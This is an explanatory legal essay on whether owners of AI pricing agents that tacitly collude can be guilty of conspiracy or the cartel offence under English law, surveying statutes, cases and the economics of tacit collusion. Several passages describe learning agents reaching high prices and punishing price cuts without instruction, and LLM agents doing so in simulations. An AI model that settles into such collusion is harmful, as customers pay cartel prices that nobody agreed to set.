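# Criminal conspiracy and AI pricing agents that collude without an agreement: the position in English law

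## What conspiracy, collusion and pricing agents are

Criminal conspiracy in English law is the offence of agreeing with another person to commit a crime. A pricing agent is software that sets a business's prices without a person approving each one. The two subjects meet when, for example, two shops selling the same item each instruct an AI agent to set prices that make as much profit as possible. After a few weeks, both agents are charging a high price and neither undercuts the other. The owners have never spoken, and the agents have exchanged no messages and responded only to each other's published prices. Customers pay what they would have paid if the owners had agreed to fix the price.

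If the owners had met, they might well have committed a crime. The question is whether they can be guilty of conspiracy when they never met and nobody, in the ordinary sense, agreed to anything. The possible defendants are the deployers, meaning the businesses that use the agents and the people inside them who decided to use them. The software itself cannot be prosecuted, because English law does not treat an AI system as a person who can stand trial. A company and its pricing manager are separate defendants, so a case may succeed against one and fail against the other.

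### The offence

Section 1(1) of the *Criminal Law Act 1977* defines statutory conspiracy, which is called "statutory" to distinguish it from conspiracy to defraud, an older offence that judges developed. A prosecutor must prove every element of the definition.

Section 1 of the *Criminal Law Act 1977* applies where someone "agrees with any other person or persons", so it requires two persons and an agreement between them. A company can be a person for this purpose, though it agrees only through human beings whose acts and state of mind the law attributes to it. Under section 2, nobody is guilty of conspiracy if the only other party is their spouse or civil partner, a child under the age of criminal responsibility, or the intended victim. Section 2 does not need to exclude software, because software is not a person and so cannot be a party to a conspiracy under section 1. A shop owner therefore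 cannot conspire with the shop's own pricing agent. The other party would have to be the rival business or somebody in it.

The Act does not define agreeing. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, takes a definition from old cases. According to *Inchoate offences*, its guidance on crimes that people plan or begin without necessarily completing, an agreement cannot be "a mere mental operation" and must involve "spoken or written words or other overt acts". Two people have not conspired if they each privately decide to commit the same crime, or if they are still negotiating and something substantial remains open. The offence is complete once they agree, so a conspirator who repents even a minute later is still guilty, but may receive a lighter sentence.

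The parties must agree "that a course of conduct shall be pursued" which, if carried out as they intend, "will necessarily amount to or involve the commission of any offence" by at least one of them. That crime is called the object offence. Because of the word "necessarily", two people who agree to share a van have not conspired to speed, even if one of them later does. Charging £20 for something is not a crime, so a pricing plan must include some act that is. The most likely object offence is the cartel offence, which an individual commits by agreeing to price-fixing or similar arrangements between competitors. A plan still counts if the facts made the offence impossible to commit. Where the object offence carries imprisonment, its maximum sentence is also the maximum for the conspiracy.

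Finally, the parties must intend that the crime take place, and under section 1(2) they must also intend or know that the facts that make the conduct criminal will exist.

### How a jury reaches a verdict

Crown Court judges take model directions from a shared handbook. Picton, Ormerod and colleagues (2024), in *The Crown Court Compendium*, illustrate conspiracy with a plan to steal a car, and give the jury three questions to answer in order:

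1. Are we sure that there was an agreement to steal a car?
2. Are we sure that the defendant joined it?
3. Are we sure that the defendant, on joining, intended that at least one other party would steal a car?

If the jurors answer "no" at any point, they must acquit. In the example, no witness heard the agreement and no document records it, and the judge tells the jury that this is not unusual, because people who plan crimes rarely write them down. Jurors should look at what everyone did and said and decide whether it makes them sure. The prosecution need not prove that anybody stole a car, or that the defendant joined at the start, had contact with all the others or took any active part.

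All of that helps a prosecutor who has only conduct to rely on. But in the same handbook, Picton and colleagues also quote a 2020 appeal, *Johnson*, in which the judges required conspirators to share a common purpose, "rather than similar or parallel purposes and designs". Two thieves who each decide to visit the same car park on the same night have parallel purposes, and the same may be true of two shops that would each like to charge £20.

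*Nigel Rush and Anor v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal's judgment on the appeals of Nigel Rush and Alec Leighton, shows how these questions arise in a real trial. The case concerned a VAT fraud that cost HMRC, the tax authority, about £20 million between 2011 and 2014. A business charges its customers VAT, subtracts the VAT it has paid to its suppliers and pays HMRC the difference. Winnington Networks Ltd sold real electronics and metals and collected real VAT on them, but then invented purchases, mainly of internet telephone services, to reduce the difference to almost nothing. For the last quarter of 2011, it declared £3,487,447 of VAT received and £3,487,321 paid, leaving £126 to pay. Rush ran the supply of copper to Winnington, and Leighton helped to finance the metal trade with loans.

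The trial judge gave the jury six questions. Was there a conspiracy to cheat HMRC through Winnington's VAT returns? Did it include the metals trading? Did the defendant know the conspiracy involved depriving HMRC of VAT it was owed? Did he join it with at least one other person? Did he intend the VAT to go unpaid? Was he dishonest in joining? The jury convicted both men in July 2024, and the judge sentenced Rush to six years and Leighton to two years and nine months.

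The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of both Rush and Leighton. Rush argued that the jury should have had to be sure he knew about the invented telephone services. The court held that the common purpose was to keep money from HMRC, and that a conspirator need not know the method. Leighton argued that the judge had not made clear enough that Leighton must have intended the plan to go ahead and intended to take part in it, actively or passively. Relying on the words of section 1, the court held that "the offence lies in the agreement". The agreed conduct need not have started, and the defendant need not be the person who is going to commit the crime. The court also relied on an earlier case, *Siracusa* (1990), as authority that a jury can infer consent from proof that a person knew what was going on, and can infer the intention to further the crime from a failure to stop it.

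Each of those rulings would be useful against a deployer. A shop owner could be a conspirator without understanding how a pricing agent works or setting a single price in person. But *Rush and Leighton* gives little help on the hardest part of the two-shop case, which is the first question on the jury's list, whether a conspiracy existed at all. Everyone at the *Rush and Leighton* trial accepted that one did, and the dispute was over who had joined it. The evidence included covert recordings of two meetings at which several of the alleged conspirators discussed the fraud.

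### How a high price holds without a word

Economists use "collusion" more loosely than criminal lawyers use "conspiracy". Suppose shops A and B each pay £10 for an item. Every day 100 customers want one and will pay up to £20. They all go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If A and B compete, they undercut each other until the price is close to £10 and the profit close to nothing. A price well above that is supra-competitive, meaning higher than competition between the same sellers would produce.

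At £20, each shop sells 50 items a day at a profit of £10 each, earning £500. If A cut its price to £19 today, it would win all 100 customers, make £9 on each and earn £900. But if B responded the next morning by cutting its price to £10 and staying there, A would earn nothing from then on, because it would only break even at £10 and would have no customers at any higher price. A is therefore choosing between £900 once and £500 every day.

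The outcome depends on how much A cares about later profit. Let *d* be the value today of £1 that arrives tomorrow, a number between 0 and 1. The steady income is then worth

500 + 500*d* + 500*d*² + … = 500/(1 − *d*)

and A does best to stay at £20 as long as

500/(1 − *d*) ≥ 900, which gives *d* ≥ 4/9.

Undercutting would be profitable for A only if it valued a pound tomorrow at less than about 44p today, and the same is true for B. No ordinary business is that impatient, so the high price is easy to sustain in this market. B's threat is also believable, because once both shops expect a price of £10, neither gains by changing its price alone.

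Collusion between A and B is explicit if they charge £20 because they communicated and agreed on it, and tacit if they reached that price and stay there by watching and responding to each other's prices. Profits and the cost to customers are the same either way. Talking helps the shops reach the high price in the first place. If both charge £12 and each earns £100 a day, the first to raise its price to £20 loses its whole £100 a day until the other follows, and it cannot be sure that the other will.

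For that reason some economists doubt that tacit collusion lasts without communication, especially among three or more sellers. The competition law professors Ezrachi and Stucke reply in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (2020) that courts and regulators in Europe and the United States have seen competitors keep prices up for long periods with no sign of contact. They point out that this happens often enough that parallel prices raise no presumption of illicit contact in either legal system. They expect it only in markets with few sellers and similar products, where rivals' prices are easy to see, a price cut brings quick retaliation, and neither newcomers nor powerful buyers can disrupt the pattern. A and B meet every condition because the example builds them in, but a third shop that opened at £15 would end the arrangement.

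Software lets sellers respond to price cuts faster, which reduces the gain from undercutting. In the example, B takes a day to react. If B took 30 days, A could collect £900 a day for a month before any punishment, and *d* would have to be at least 0.97 for the high price to hold. If B's software responded within the hour and customers came evenly around the clock, undercutting would earn A about £17 extra before B reacted. Ezrachi and Stucke cite a European Commission inquiry of 2015–16 in which about half of the retailers tracked competitors' prices online, and 67% of those used software to do it.

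Tacit collusion differs from tacit agreement, which is a legal term for a real agreement that the parties reached without express words and that a court finds from their conduct. Suppose A's owner catches the eye of B's owner across the street, changes the price in the window from £12 to £20 and waits. B's owner nods and does the same. A jury could find that they agreed, though neither spoke. A lawyer would call this a tacit agreement, but an economist would class it as explicit collusion because a nod is a communication.

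Suppose instead that there is no look or nod. A raises its price, and B notices, works out that following is more profitable than undercutting, and follows. This is tacit collusion, and the two prices move exactly as they did before. Whether it can also be a tacit agreement is disputed. The CPS formula supports either answer, because private reasoning is only a mental operation, but changing a price in public is an overt act that the other shop can see. Ezrachi and Stucke define tacit collusion as involving no illegal agreement, but they are describing how competition law treats it on both sides of the Atlantic, so their definition cannot settle what an English jury may infer from conduct.

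### Pricing agents, and four ways into collusion

The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithmic Competition* (2023) defines an algorithm as "a list of operations that transform an input into an output". A pricing algorithm takes inputs such as stock, demand and rivals' prices, and outputs a price. Some are one-line rules, such as charging a penny less than the cheapest rival but never less than cost. Others learn by trying out prices and moving towards the ones that earned more. The newest are agents built on large language models, which a shopkeeper can instruct in plain English.

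Airlines, hotels and retailers have used pricing algorithms for decades. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the United Kingdom's competition regulator, says in its guidance post *AI and collusion* (2026) that language models have made powerful pricing tools cheap and widely available. In March 2026 the CMA thought that business use of AI agents might still be modest, though interest had surged, and noted that language-model agents had reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets. Algorithms were producing prices that nobody chose well before this. In 2011 one raised the price of a biology book on Amazon, Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, to $23,698,655.93.

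The extent to which deployers themselves cause a high price varies a great deal. *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2017) sorts the possibilities into four categories, which the CMA still uses. The examples in the table below apply these categories to shops A and B, and the last two columns give Ezrachi and Stucke's own assessment.

| Category | What A and B might do | Evidence of agreement | Role of intent |
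| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messenger | The owners agree on £20 and use software to keep to it | Strong | Limited |
| Hub and spoke | Both shops take their prices from the same supplier | Mixed | Helps to show the purpose and likely effect |
| Predictable agent | Each owner separately sets software to follow price rises and punish cuts | None | Shows motive and awareness |
| Digital eye | Each owner tells a learning agent to maximise profit | None | No evidence of any |

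These ratings come mostly from American antitrust law and partly from European law. They are a good guide to what the facts would look like, but a weaker guide to how a jury would apply section 1.

The messenger cases are the easy ones, because people agreed before any software ran. In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. A year earlier, American prosecutors had charged a seller named David Topkins over a similar poster scheme. Competitors can also use a computer system to negotiate. Ezrachi and Stucke recount a case from the early 1990s in which the United States government alleged that airlines had bargained through the prices and dates they filed in a shared fare database. An airline would allegedly file a higher fare with a future start date, watch what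 the others filed, and adjust, sometimes for weeks, until all of them had committed to the same increase.

A hub is harder to judge. Suppose shops A and B each send their costs to one software firm, the hub, which works out the most profitable price for both. Each shop has plainly agreed something with the firm, but it is less clear whether the shops have agreed anything with each other through it. The CMA warns that passing confidential information between rivals in this way can break competition law. Judges call the criminal counterpart a wheel conspiracy, in which one person at the centre recruits the others separately. Picton and colleagues give the rule that every defendant must know of a larger scheme and be joining it. A shop that buys a popular pricing tool with no idea who else uses it would fall outside that rule, but it would be much closer to conspiracy if it signed up because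 the salesman had promised that its rival was on board and that their prices would rise together. Ezrachi and Stucke (2024) have argued that price competition can suffer even when rivals use several different hubs, in which case a prosecutor could not point to a single centre.

With predictable agents, the firms have no contact and no supplier linking them, but humans design the strategy. A's owner instructs its software to follow any price increase by B and to match any cut at once, and expects B's owner to see the sense in doing the same. The owners independently pick similar software, which then prices in parallel. Ezrachi and Stucke describe this as parallel thinking on two levels and see no agreement in it. Shared information, or staff who moved from one firm to the other, might support a finding of a concerted practice, competition law's term for knowing cooperation that falls short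 of an agreement.

The two shops described at the beginning are examples of what Ezrachi and Stucke call the digital eye. Neither owner wrote a rule about following price increases or punishing price cuts. The agents arrived at one by trial and error because it was profitable. Ezrachi and Stucke assume that the deployers have even forbidden illegal price-fixing, and that the deployers see tacit collusion as one of several possible results but cannot predict whether it will happen or how long it will last. That assumption is realistic on the day the agent starts work and becomes less so with time. If A's owner checks the records after two months, sees that B has followed every increase and that no price cut has ever increased profit, and leaves the agent running, the software behaves as it did the day before, but the owner now knows what it is doing.

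## Which crime the deployers would have agreed to commit

Charging a high price is not itself a crime, so anyone prosecuting the owners of shops A and B for statutory conspiracy must first identify the offence they allegedly agreed to commit.

The Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998 bans agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition, but a breach is not a crime. The CMA can fine the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and ask a court to disqualify its directors for up to 15 years. Practitioners sometimes call a breach a "civil offence", as Legal 500's *United Kingdom Cartels*, a guide for lawyers, does, but an "offence" in section 1 of the Criminal Law Act 1977 means something that a criminal court can try. Two owners who expressly agreed to break Chapter I would therefore be conspirators only if what they planned was also a crime under some other law.

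### The cartel offence, clause by clause

The cartel offence in Part 6 of the Enterprise Act 2002 is the crime closest to the facts. Under section 188, an individual is guilty if he "agrees with one or more other persons to make or implement" certain arrangements relating to at least two businesses, or to cause someone else to do so.

Only "an individual" can commit the offence. If shop A is a company, its owner and its pricing manager can be charged, but the company cannot. The government's explanatory notes to *Section 188* add that the individual need not have had authority to act for the business. The individual also need not work for one of the competitors. Peter Whittle, who pleaded guilty in 2008, was a consultant whom the members of a cartel paid to run it, so a person who supplies pricing software to both shops is not exempt merely because he sells nothing in their market.

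Section 188 does not define "agrees". Citing the CMA's guidance on prosecutions, the barrister Matthew O'Regan (2017) writes in *Criminal enforcement of competition law* that a concerted practice, such as an exchange of information, is not enough. The law firm Ashurst's *The UK criminal cartel offence* gives an example from the same guidance. A person who passes confidential future prices to a competitor does not commit the offence by doing that alone, because there is no agreement yet, though the message may be evidence of one. The owners in the two-shop case have done less than that. Guidance does not bind a court, which could read "agrees" more widely than the CMA does. But in England only the Serious Fraud Office, the CMA or someone with the CMA's consent can prosecute the offence, so the CMA's reading matters in practice.

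The words "make or implement, or to cause" are wide enough to cover arrangements carried out by software. If the owners agree on a price of £20 and each tells an agent to hold it, they have agreed to cause an arrangement to be implemented, and it is no defence that a machine sets the price. But "agrees" governs all of these verbs, so an owner who implements a high price without having agreed to do so is outside the section, even if his customers pay what a cartel would have charged.

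Section 188 then lists the arrangements covered: fixing prices, limiting supply or production, dividing up customers or the supply to particular customers, and rigging bids. The owners need not agree on a figure, because the section covers fixing a price "directly or indirectly". The explanatory notes give agreements on relative price levels, price ranges, discounts and methods of quotation as likely examples of indirect fixing. A promise by each owner to follow the other's increases would probably qualify, and a promise to run the same pricing rule in both shops might too. The offence applies only to businesses at the same level of the supply chain, so in a hub-and-spoke case shop A's contract with the software firm is not enough.

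Price-fixing must also be reciprocal, meaning that the arrangements would fix B's price as well as A's. The same rule applies to limits on supply or production, but is unnecessary for sharing customers and rigging bids, which are two-sided by nature. Suppose A's owner promises B's owner never to charge less than B, and B's owner promises nothing in return. There is no offence, because B may still charge whatever it likes. If two pricing agents both charge £20, their matching prices alone do not satisfy the requirement. The section's test is what the arrangements would do "if operating as the parties to the agreement intend", and matching prices are only evidence of that.

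The same phrase makes a failed cartel criminal. Owners who agree on £20 and abandon the plan overnight have already committed the offence. Ashurst points out that the prosecution need not prove an intention to restrict competition, as long as the arrangements would have fixed prices if they had worked as planned. The phrase is harder to apply to learning agents, because an owner's intention may form after the agent starts work. An owner who had no plan for B's price when he switched the agent on may want it to stay high once he has read the records. But the section refers to the intentions of "the parties to the agreement", and wanting a rival to keep its price high does not make him a party to an agreement.

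### Dishonesty, openness and legal advice

The cartel offence, as Parliament passed it in 2002, applied only to someone who "dishonestly agrees". Jurors had to decide whether ordinary honest people would think the conduct dishonest, and then whether the defendant knew that they would. *The Quiet Decline of the UK Cartel Offence*, by the competition law scholar Angus MacCulloch, describes how this test worked at the 2015 trial of two men from firms that made steel water tanks. Neither disputed what he had done. Their lawyers told the jury that they were trying to keep struggling businesses alive, drove second-hand cars and were still paying off their mortgages. The jury acquitted both in under three hours.

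Parliament removed the word "dishonestly" from the offence in the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, but only for agreements made on or after 1 April 2014. A deployer who agrees on prices today cannot avoid liability by showing that he meant well. But the change may help a deployer who has not obviously agreed to anything. MacCulloch notes that the dishonesty requirement used to keep harmless or innocent conduct out of a broadly worded offence. Without it, courts must rely much more on the word "agrees" to exclude such conduct. If they stretched that word to cover parallel pricing, they would have little left to protect a shopkeeper who had simply noticed what his rival charged, which is a good reason not to stretch it.

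Parliament did add some protection for people who act openly. Section 188A, inserted into the *Enterprise Act 2002* in 2013, takes an arrangement outside the offence in several situations:

- the customers receive details of it before they agree to buy;
- in the case of bid-rigging, the person inviting bids receives the details by the time a bid arrives;
- the parties publish the details in the London, Edinburgh or Belfast Gazette before putting the arrangement into effect;
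- the parties make the agreement in order to comply with a legal requirement.

The details are the names of the businesses, the products, and enough about the arrangement to show why it might be criminal. Displaying a price of £20 on a website does not disclose these details, because a customer who sees the price learns nothing about any link with B. An owner who believes he has no arrangement with anybody will not think he has anything to publish.

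Section 188B contains three defences, and the defendant has to establish the one he relies on. He may show that when he made the agreement he did not intend to conceal its nature from customers, that he did not intend to conceal it from the CMA, or that he took reasonable steps beforehand to put the arrangements before a professional legal adviser. MacCulloch says the last defence "beggars belief", and Ashurst observes that it would seem to protect somebody who was told the plan was illegal and went ahead anyway.

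The first two defences could matter a lot to deployers. If a jury inferred an agreement purely from the way the two shops' prices moved, A's owner could answer that he had concealed nothing, since both shops posted every price in public, he kept the agent's records, and it never crossed his mind that there was an arrangement to hide. The prosecutor would reply that customers could see the prices but not the connection between them. That is a fair reply, but the defence depends on what the owner intended, and an owner who drifted into coordination could use it much more easily than one who met a competitor in a hotel room booked under a false name. His defence is weaker if the prosecution can show that he understood the pattern and told his staff to keep quiet about it.

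The maximum penalty is five years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both. A court can also disqualify a guilty director for up to 15 years and confiscate the proceeds.

### A thin record

According to MacCulloch, a report commissioned in 2001 by the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), a predecessor of the CMA, predicted between six and nine prosecutions a year. O'Regan counted only four in total by May 2017.

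| Case | Defendants | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marine hose (2008) | Two Dunlop employees and a consultant | All pleaded guilty; after an appeal, sentences ran from 20 months to two and a half years |
| Airline fuel surcharges (2010) | Four current and former British Airways managers | The trial collapsed over emails, apparently more than 70,000, that the OFT had not disclosed |
| Steel water tanks (2014–15) | Three men from rival manufacturers | One pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence; the jury acquitted the other two |
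| Concrete drainage products (2016–17) | One director | He pleaded guilty and received a curfew among other penalties |

These cases produced five convictions, all on guilty pleas. Little has happened since. Kingsley Napley's *Cartel Crackdown?* (2018) noted that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ended its 2017/18 financial year with no criminal cartel investigations open. As of August 2018, Ashurst knew of no prosecution under the version of the offence that does not require dishonesty. The most recent official figures cover only bid-rigging. The CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (September 2026) reports that the authority has completed seven such cases since 2014, fining 31 companies more than £129 million and securing 14 director disqualifications but only two criminal convictions. Legal 500's guide, also current in 2026, counts only a "handful" of successful criminal prosecutions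 since the offence began.

The record is discouraging for anyone who hopes to prosecute deployers, though the steel tank acquittals are a weaker guide than they look, because those defendants won on dishonesty, which the offence no longer requires. The successful cases are more telling because prosecutors could prove that people had talked to one another. Whittle used code names and sent the marine hose cartel monthly reports, and investigators secretly recorded a meeting of the tank makers and several meetings of the concrete firms. For the same reason, none of the four cases produced an authoritative ruling on how little can count as agreeing under section 188. The defendants admitted the agreement, fought on dishonesty, or went free because of the emails.

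### Agreeing to agree

A person commits the cartel offence by agreeing to fix prices, so a charge of conspiracy to commit it would, oddly, allege that the owners of A and B agreed that one of them would agree to fix prices. If they have already agreed that both shops will charge £20, they have committed the cartel offence itself, and the conspiracy charge only repeats it. If they have agreed on nothing, they have committed neither crime, so a prosecutor who cannot prove the agreement for section 188 gains nothing by charging conspiracy instead.

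"Agreement" may have a wider meaning in the 1977 Act than in the 2002 Act, but that would not help the prosecutor. If a loose meeting of minds is enough for conspiracy but section 188 requires something stricter, the owners' loose agreement must still be a plan for someone to commit the cartel offence, and committing that offence means agreeing in the strict sense. Owners who expect their agents to keep prices high without a strict agreement are not planning one. If the loose meaning applies to both Acts, the prosecutor can charge the cartel offence directly and does not need to charge conspiracy.

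Conspiracy can add something, but only where two people really did agree. Suppose two directors of shop A agree that one of them will propose £20 to B's owner the next day. B's owner knows nothing about it, so there is no agreement with a competitor yet, only an agreement between the directors that one of them will make one. This arguably falls directly under section 188, since the directors have agreed "to cause" a price-fixing arrangement between two businesses, and the section does not expressly require the other party to their agreement to work for the rival. The explanatory notes suggest otherwise, because they state that in price-fixing "the other party must reciprocally have intended" the result. If the notes are right, section 188 does not cover the directors' agreement, but conspiracy does.

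A company might also be guilty of conspiracy, because the agreement need only be that at least one of the conspirators will commit the offence. If the law attributes an agreement to Shop A Ltd, the company could in principle conspire with B's owner for him and A's manager to commit a crime that the company itself cannot commit.

Charging conspiracy may also give the prosecutor a procedural advantage. The defences in section 188B are for an individual "charged with an offence under section 188(1)", so a defendant charged with conspiracy, under a different Act, would lose them on a literal reading. A court would have reason to resist that result, because a plan that leaves everyone involved with a complete defence does not "necessarily amount to" an offence. The prosecutor would not gain a longer sentence, since the maximum is five years on either charge.

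Parliament evidently thought that conspiracy to commit the cartel offence was possible. Section 191, as passed in 2002, allowed the government to arrange extradition under the Extradition Act 1870 for the cartel offence, conspiracy to commit it and attempts to commit it. But the section created no new crime, and listing conspiracy and attempt alongside an offence may have been only a drafting habit. The section is consistent with the lunch example and does not remove the need for an agreement.

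Of the two add-ons in that list, attempt is the more interesting for a prosecutor, because one person can commit it alone. If A's owner emails B's owner to propose a price of £20 and B's owner refuses, A's owner has arguably attempted the cartel offence. But he must have been trying to reach an agreement, and an owner who merely tells a learning agent to maximise profit is not trying to agree with anyone.

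### Conspiracy to defraud

When Parliament replaced most of the judge-made law of conspiracy in 1977, it kept conspiracy to defraud. Broadly, two or more people commit this offence if they agree to use dishonest means to damage somebody else's economic interests, even if what they agree to do is not itself a crime. Secret price-fixing looks like a natural example, since customers who pay £20 instead of something close to £10 are worse off, and the English courts treated it as one for a little over a year.

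The case that settled the point concerned Ian Norris, the former chief executive of Morgan Crucible, a carbon products manufacturer. As the High Court's *Norris v United States of America & Ors* (2007) records, the United States accused him of fixing prices with European competitors between 1989 and 2000 and asked for his extradition. He could be extradited on that charge only if the same conduct would have been criminal in England, and the cartel offence did not exist until 2003. The American government therefore argued that he had conspired to defraud his customers. The High Court accepted that secret price-fixing could be conspiracy to defraud, but in March 2008 the House of Lords, then the highest court, disagreed.

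In *Norris v Government of the United States of America*, the House of Lords held that price-fixing was not a crime at common law without "aggravating features" such as fraud, misrepresentation, violence or intimidation. *House of Lords Hands Norris a Victory in Extradition Battle* (2008), a memorandum by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, summarises the historical part of the reasoning. No prosecutor had ever obtained a conviction for price-fixing alone, and Parliament, ministers, judges and textbooks had consistently treated it as something other than a crime. Norris would therefore have been punished years later for conduct that nobody could have known was criminal.

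The rest of the reasoning bears more closely on pricing agents. *Dishonesty may not be deceptive* (2008), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, quotes the key passages. For a fraud, the dishonesty must cause the loss, and secrecy about a cartel does not, because, according to the post, customers would have paid the same price if the sellers had told them about it. The Lords also refused to treat a price as an implied statement about how the seller arrived at it, which they thought would be "dangerous and impractical".

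The Lords decided *R v GG plc* on the same day, and the allegations were considerably worse for the defendants. Prosecutors had accused a group of drug companies and executives of fixing the prices that the National Health Service paid for antibiotics and the blood thinner warfarin between 1996 and 2000. The allegations about the antibiotics included some fifteen meetings held under the pretext of discussing packaging, minutes invented afterwards, false explanations for shortages, and price lists that differed by 2% so that they would not look coordinated. The Lords still found the charge defective, because the prosecutors had assumed that price-fixing was fraudulent if the defendants did it secretly and deceptively, and had not specified the lies that might have made it a fraud.

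The prosecution went back to the trial judge with a new charge that did list the deceptions, and he refused to allow it. The Court of Appeal's *GG Plc, R v (No.2)* (2008) gives his reasons. Any secret cartel has to tell some lies to stay secret, and the judge could not see how a jury would separate those from lies that were the means of defrauding the health service. He called the line "so obscure that no jury should be expected to identify it". He also found too little evidence that giving false reasons for price rises had been part of the conspiracy. The Court of Appeal declined to interfere, though its phrase "whatever we think of the ultimate result" suggests that the judges were not entirely comfortable with the outcome.

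If the drug companies escaped conviction, it is hard to see how A and B could be guilty on the bare facts. They held no meetings and told no lies, and everyone could see their prices. Their agents might happen to settle at £19.95 and £20.05, which would look less coordinated than two identical prices. But the drug companies allegedly made their prices look less coordinated on purpose, and the case against them still failed. Conspiracy to defraud also requires an agreement, even though it does not require an object offence.

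### Crimes that one person can commit alone

To avoid this circularity, a prosecutor needs an object offence that does not itself consist of agreeing. The best candidate is fraud by false representation under the Fraud Act 2006. A person commits it by dishonestly saying something that he knows is, or might be, untrue or misleading, intending to make a gain or cause a loss by saying it. In *Norris*, the Lords accepted that the criminal law applies when price-fixers make a positively misleading statement, such as a claim that their offers are competitive.

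Conspiracy to commit fraud is most likely to arise where contracts are awarded by tender, because a buyer can ask each bidder to sign a declaration that it has bid independently. The CMA's paper on bid-rigging describes a cartel among demolition firms in which one sent a rival its own pricing document and told it to bid "some 8% to 10% above this". Suppose two such firms also agreed to sign declarations of independence. Each declaration would be a lie told to win money, and their agreement to sign would be a conspiracy to commit fraud, whether or not the cartel offence applied.

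With pricing agents, whether a statement on a tender form is false depends on its wording. Suppose A and B now sell to a hospital by tender, their agents set the bids, and the agents have learned from past tenders to keep them high. If the form says "we have not agreed this price with any competitor", the statement is false only if there was an agreement, so the prosecutor must still prove one. If the form says "we set this price without regard to any competitor's prices", it is false as soon as A's agent bases its bid on what B has charged before, even if A and B have agreed nothing.

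A's owner could therefore commit fraud alone by signing the second form, if he knows how the agent works and signs dishonestly. A conspiracy requires a second person, who need not be B. If he and his sales manager both read the agent's records, realise that the declaration is untrue and decide to submit it anyway to win the contract, they have conspired with each other. They could be convicted of conspiracy even if the competitors had no contact, but only for the lie to the hospital, and owners could avoid liability by declining to sign or by describing their pricing accurately. An owner also could not be convicted on this basis if he honestly believed the declaration because he had never looked at how the agent reached its prices.

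Ordinary shops don't sign declarations, but their advertising might sometimes serve the same purpose. If A promised on its website that "we check our rival's prices every day so that you never overpay", while A's owner knew that the agent used those checks to keep both shops' prices up, a jury could find that dishonest. A slogan such as "great prices" would be far too vague.

Market manipulation can also be committed without an agreement. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it is an offence, in certain circumstances, to create a false or misleading impression of the market in an investment or of its price. If two trading firms agree to run agents that place large orders and cancel them to mislead other traders, they have agreed to commit that crime, and a conspiracy charge would not be circular. If each firm's agent learns the tactic independently, there is no agreement between the firms.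 Convictions for rigging financial prices have also been vulnerable to challenge. Law360's *Ex-Barclays Traders Overturn Rate-Rigging Convictions* reported in October 2026 that five former traders at the bank had overturned convictions for manipulating benchmark interest rates.

The Act applies to investments, so it would not cover A and B if they sell kettles. On the original facts, they have signed no declarations and made no claims about how they set their prices, which also rules out fraud. That leaves the cartel offence, which raises the question of whether the two owners agreed.

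## The view that without an agreement there is no conspiracy

The simplest answer is that the owners of A and B did not conspire, because they agreed to nothing, however much their customers overpaid. The argument for this view comes mostly from the wording of section 1 and from cases in which people came much closer to agreeing than A and B did.

### An agreement is not the same thing as its result

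Section 1(1) of the *Criminal Law Act 1977* applies to someone who agrees on a course of conduct that will be criminal "if the agreement is carried out in accordance with their intentions". The word "if" allows for an agreement that is never carried out. People who make such an agreement are still guilty, because the agreement itself is the offence, as the trial judge told the jury in *Rush and Leighton*. The agreement must therefore be separate from the conduct. If charging the same £20 were itself an agreement to charge £20, nobody could make that agreement without carrying it out, and the "if" would be pointless.

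In *Churchill v Walton* (1967), the House of Lords quashed a bookkeeper's conviction for conspiracy. He had joined in an agreement to run vehicles on cheap, tax-rebated oil, without knowing that nobody had repaid the rebate. Viscount Dilhorne said that the question was "What did they agree to do?" The decision depended on what the bookkeeper knew, and nobody doubted that there was an agreement, but the question is a useful test in any conspiracy trial. If two car thieves are on trial, the answer is that they agreed to steal a car. The only way to answer for A and B is to describe what their agents ended up doing. Nobody can say on what day the owners agreed, or what they had agreed to do if their costs rose to £12 or a third shop opened.

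A prosecutor can still use prices as evidence. The Law Commission, the public body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, accepts in *Conspiracy and Attempts* (2009) that an agreement can be "tacit, or inferred from collaborative action of certain kinds". The defence can accept that too. The owner who nods across the street has agreed, and a jury might infer from later events that he must have nodded. But jurors would have to be sure that something of the kind happened, and they would expect to see identical prices even if it had not.

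### Negotiation, and wanting the same thing

In *R v Walker* (1962), the defendant had discussed stealing a payroll with other people and then dropped out. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed his conviction for conspiracy because the prosecution had not proved that the talks had got beyond negotiation before he left. Parliament based the 1977 Act on the Law Commission's *Report on Conspiracy and Criminal Law Reform* (1976), which cites *Walker* and states that "nothing less than full agreement will suffice". The case against A's owner is weaker than the case against Walker, who had at least discussed a criminal proposal, because A's owner has never taken part in a discussion that could have ended in agreement.

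The same passage of the report also rules out "common purpose without agreement". The Law Commission added that people who share a purpose may be guilty as accomplices if somebody commits the crime. That would not help a prosecutor here, because the crime in question is the cartel offence, which also requires an agreement.

Well before the 2020 appeal in *Johnson*, courts had held that parallel purposes are not enough for a conspiracy. In *Mehta v Regina* (2012), a fraud appeal, Lord Justice Toulson said that conspirators need a shared design, which is "not the same as similar but separate designs". A few weeks later, in *Shillam v Regina* (2013), he and two other judges quashed a conviction for conspiracy to supply cocaine. According to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, the trial judge's directions had allowed jurors to convict without being sure that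 all the alleged conspirators were in the same conspiracy. Exchange Chambers' *When is a conspiracy not a conspiracy?*, a barristers' note on a later appeal, says that a general intention to supply cocaine is not enough.

The best-known case of this kind is *R v Griffiths* (1965). The government was paying farmers about 70% of the cost of spreading agricultural lime, and prosecutors accused a supplier named Griffiths, his bookkeeper and seven farmers of a single conspiracy to claim too much. The Court of Criminal Appeal said the prosecution should have charged Griffiths and the bookkeeper with conspiracy and brought a separate case against each farmer.

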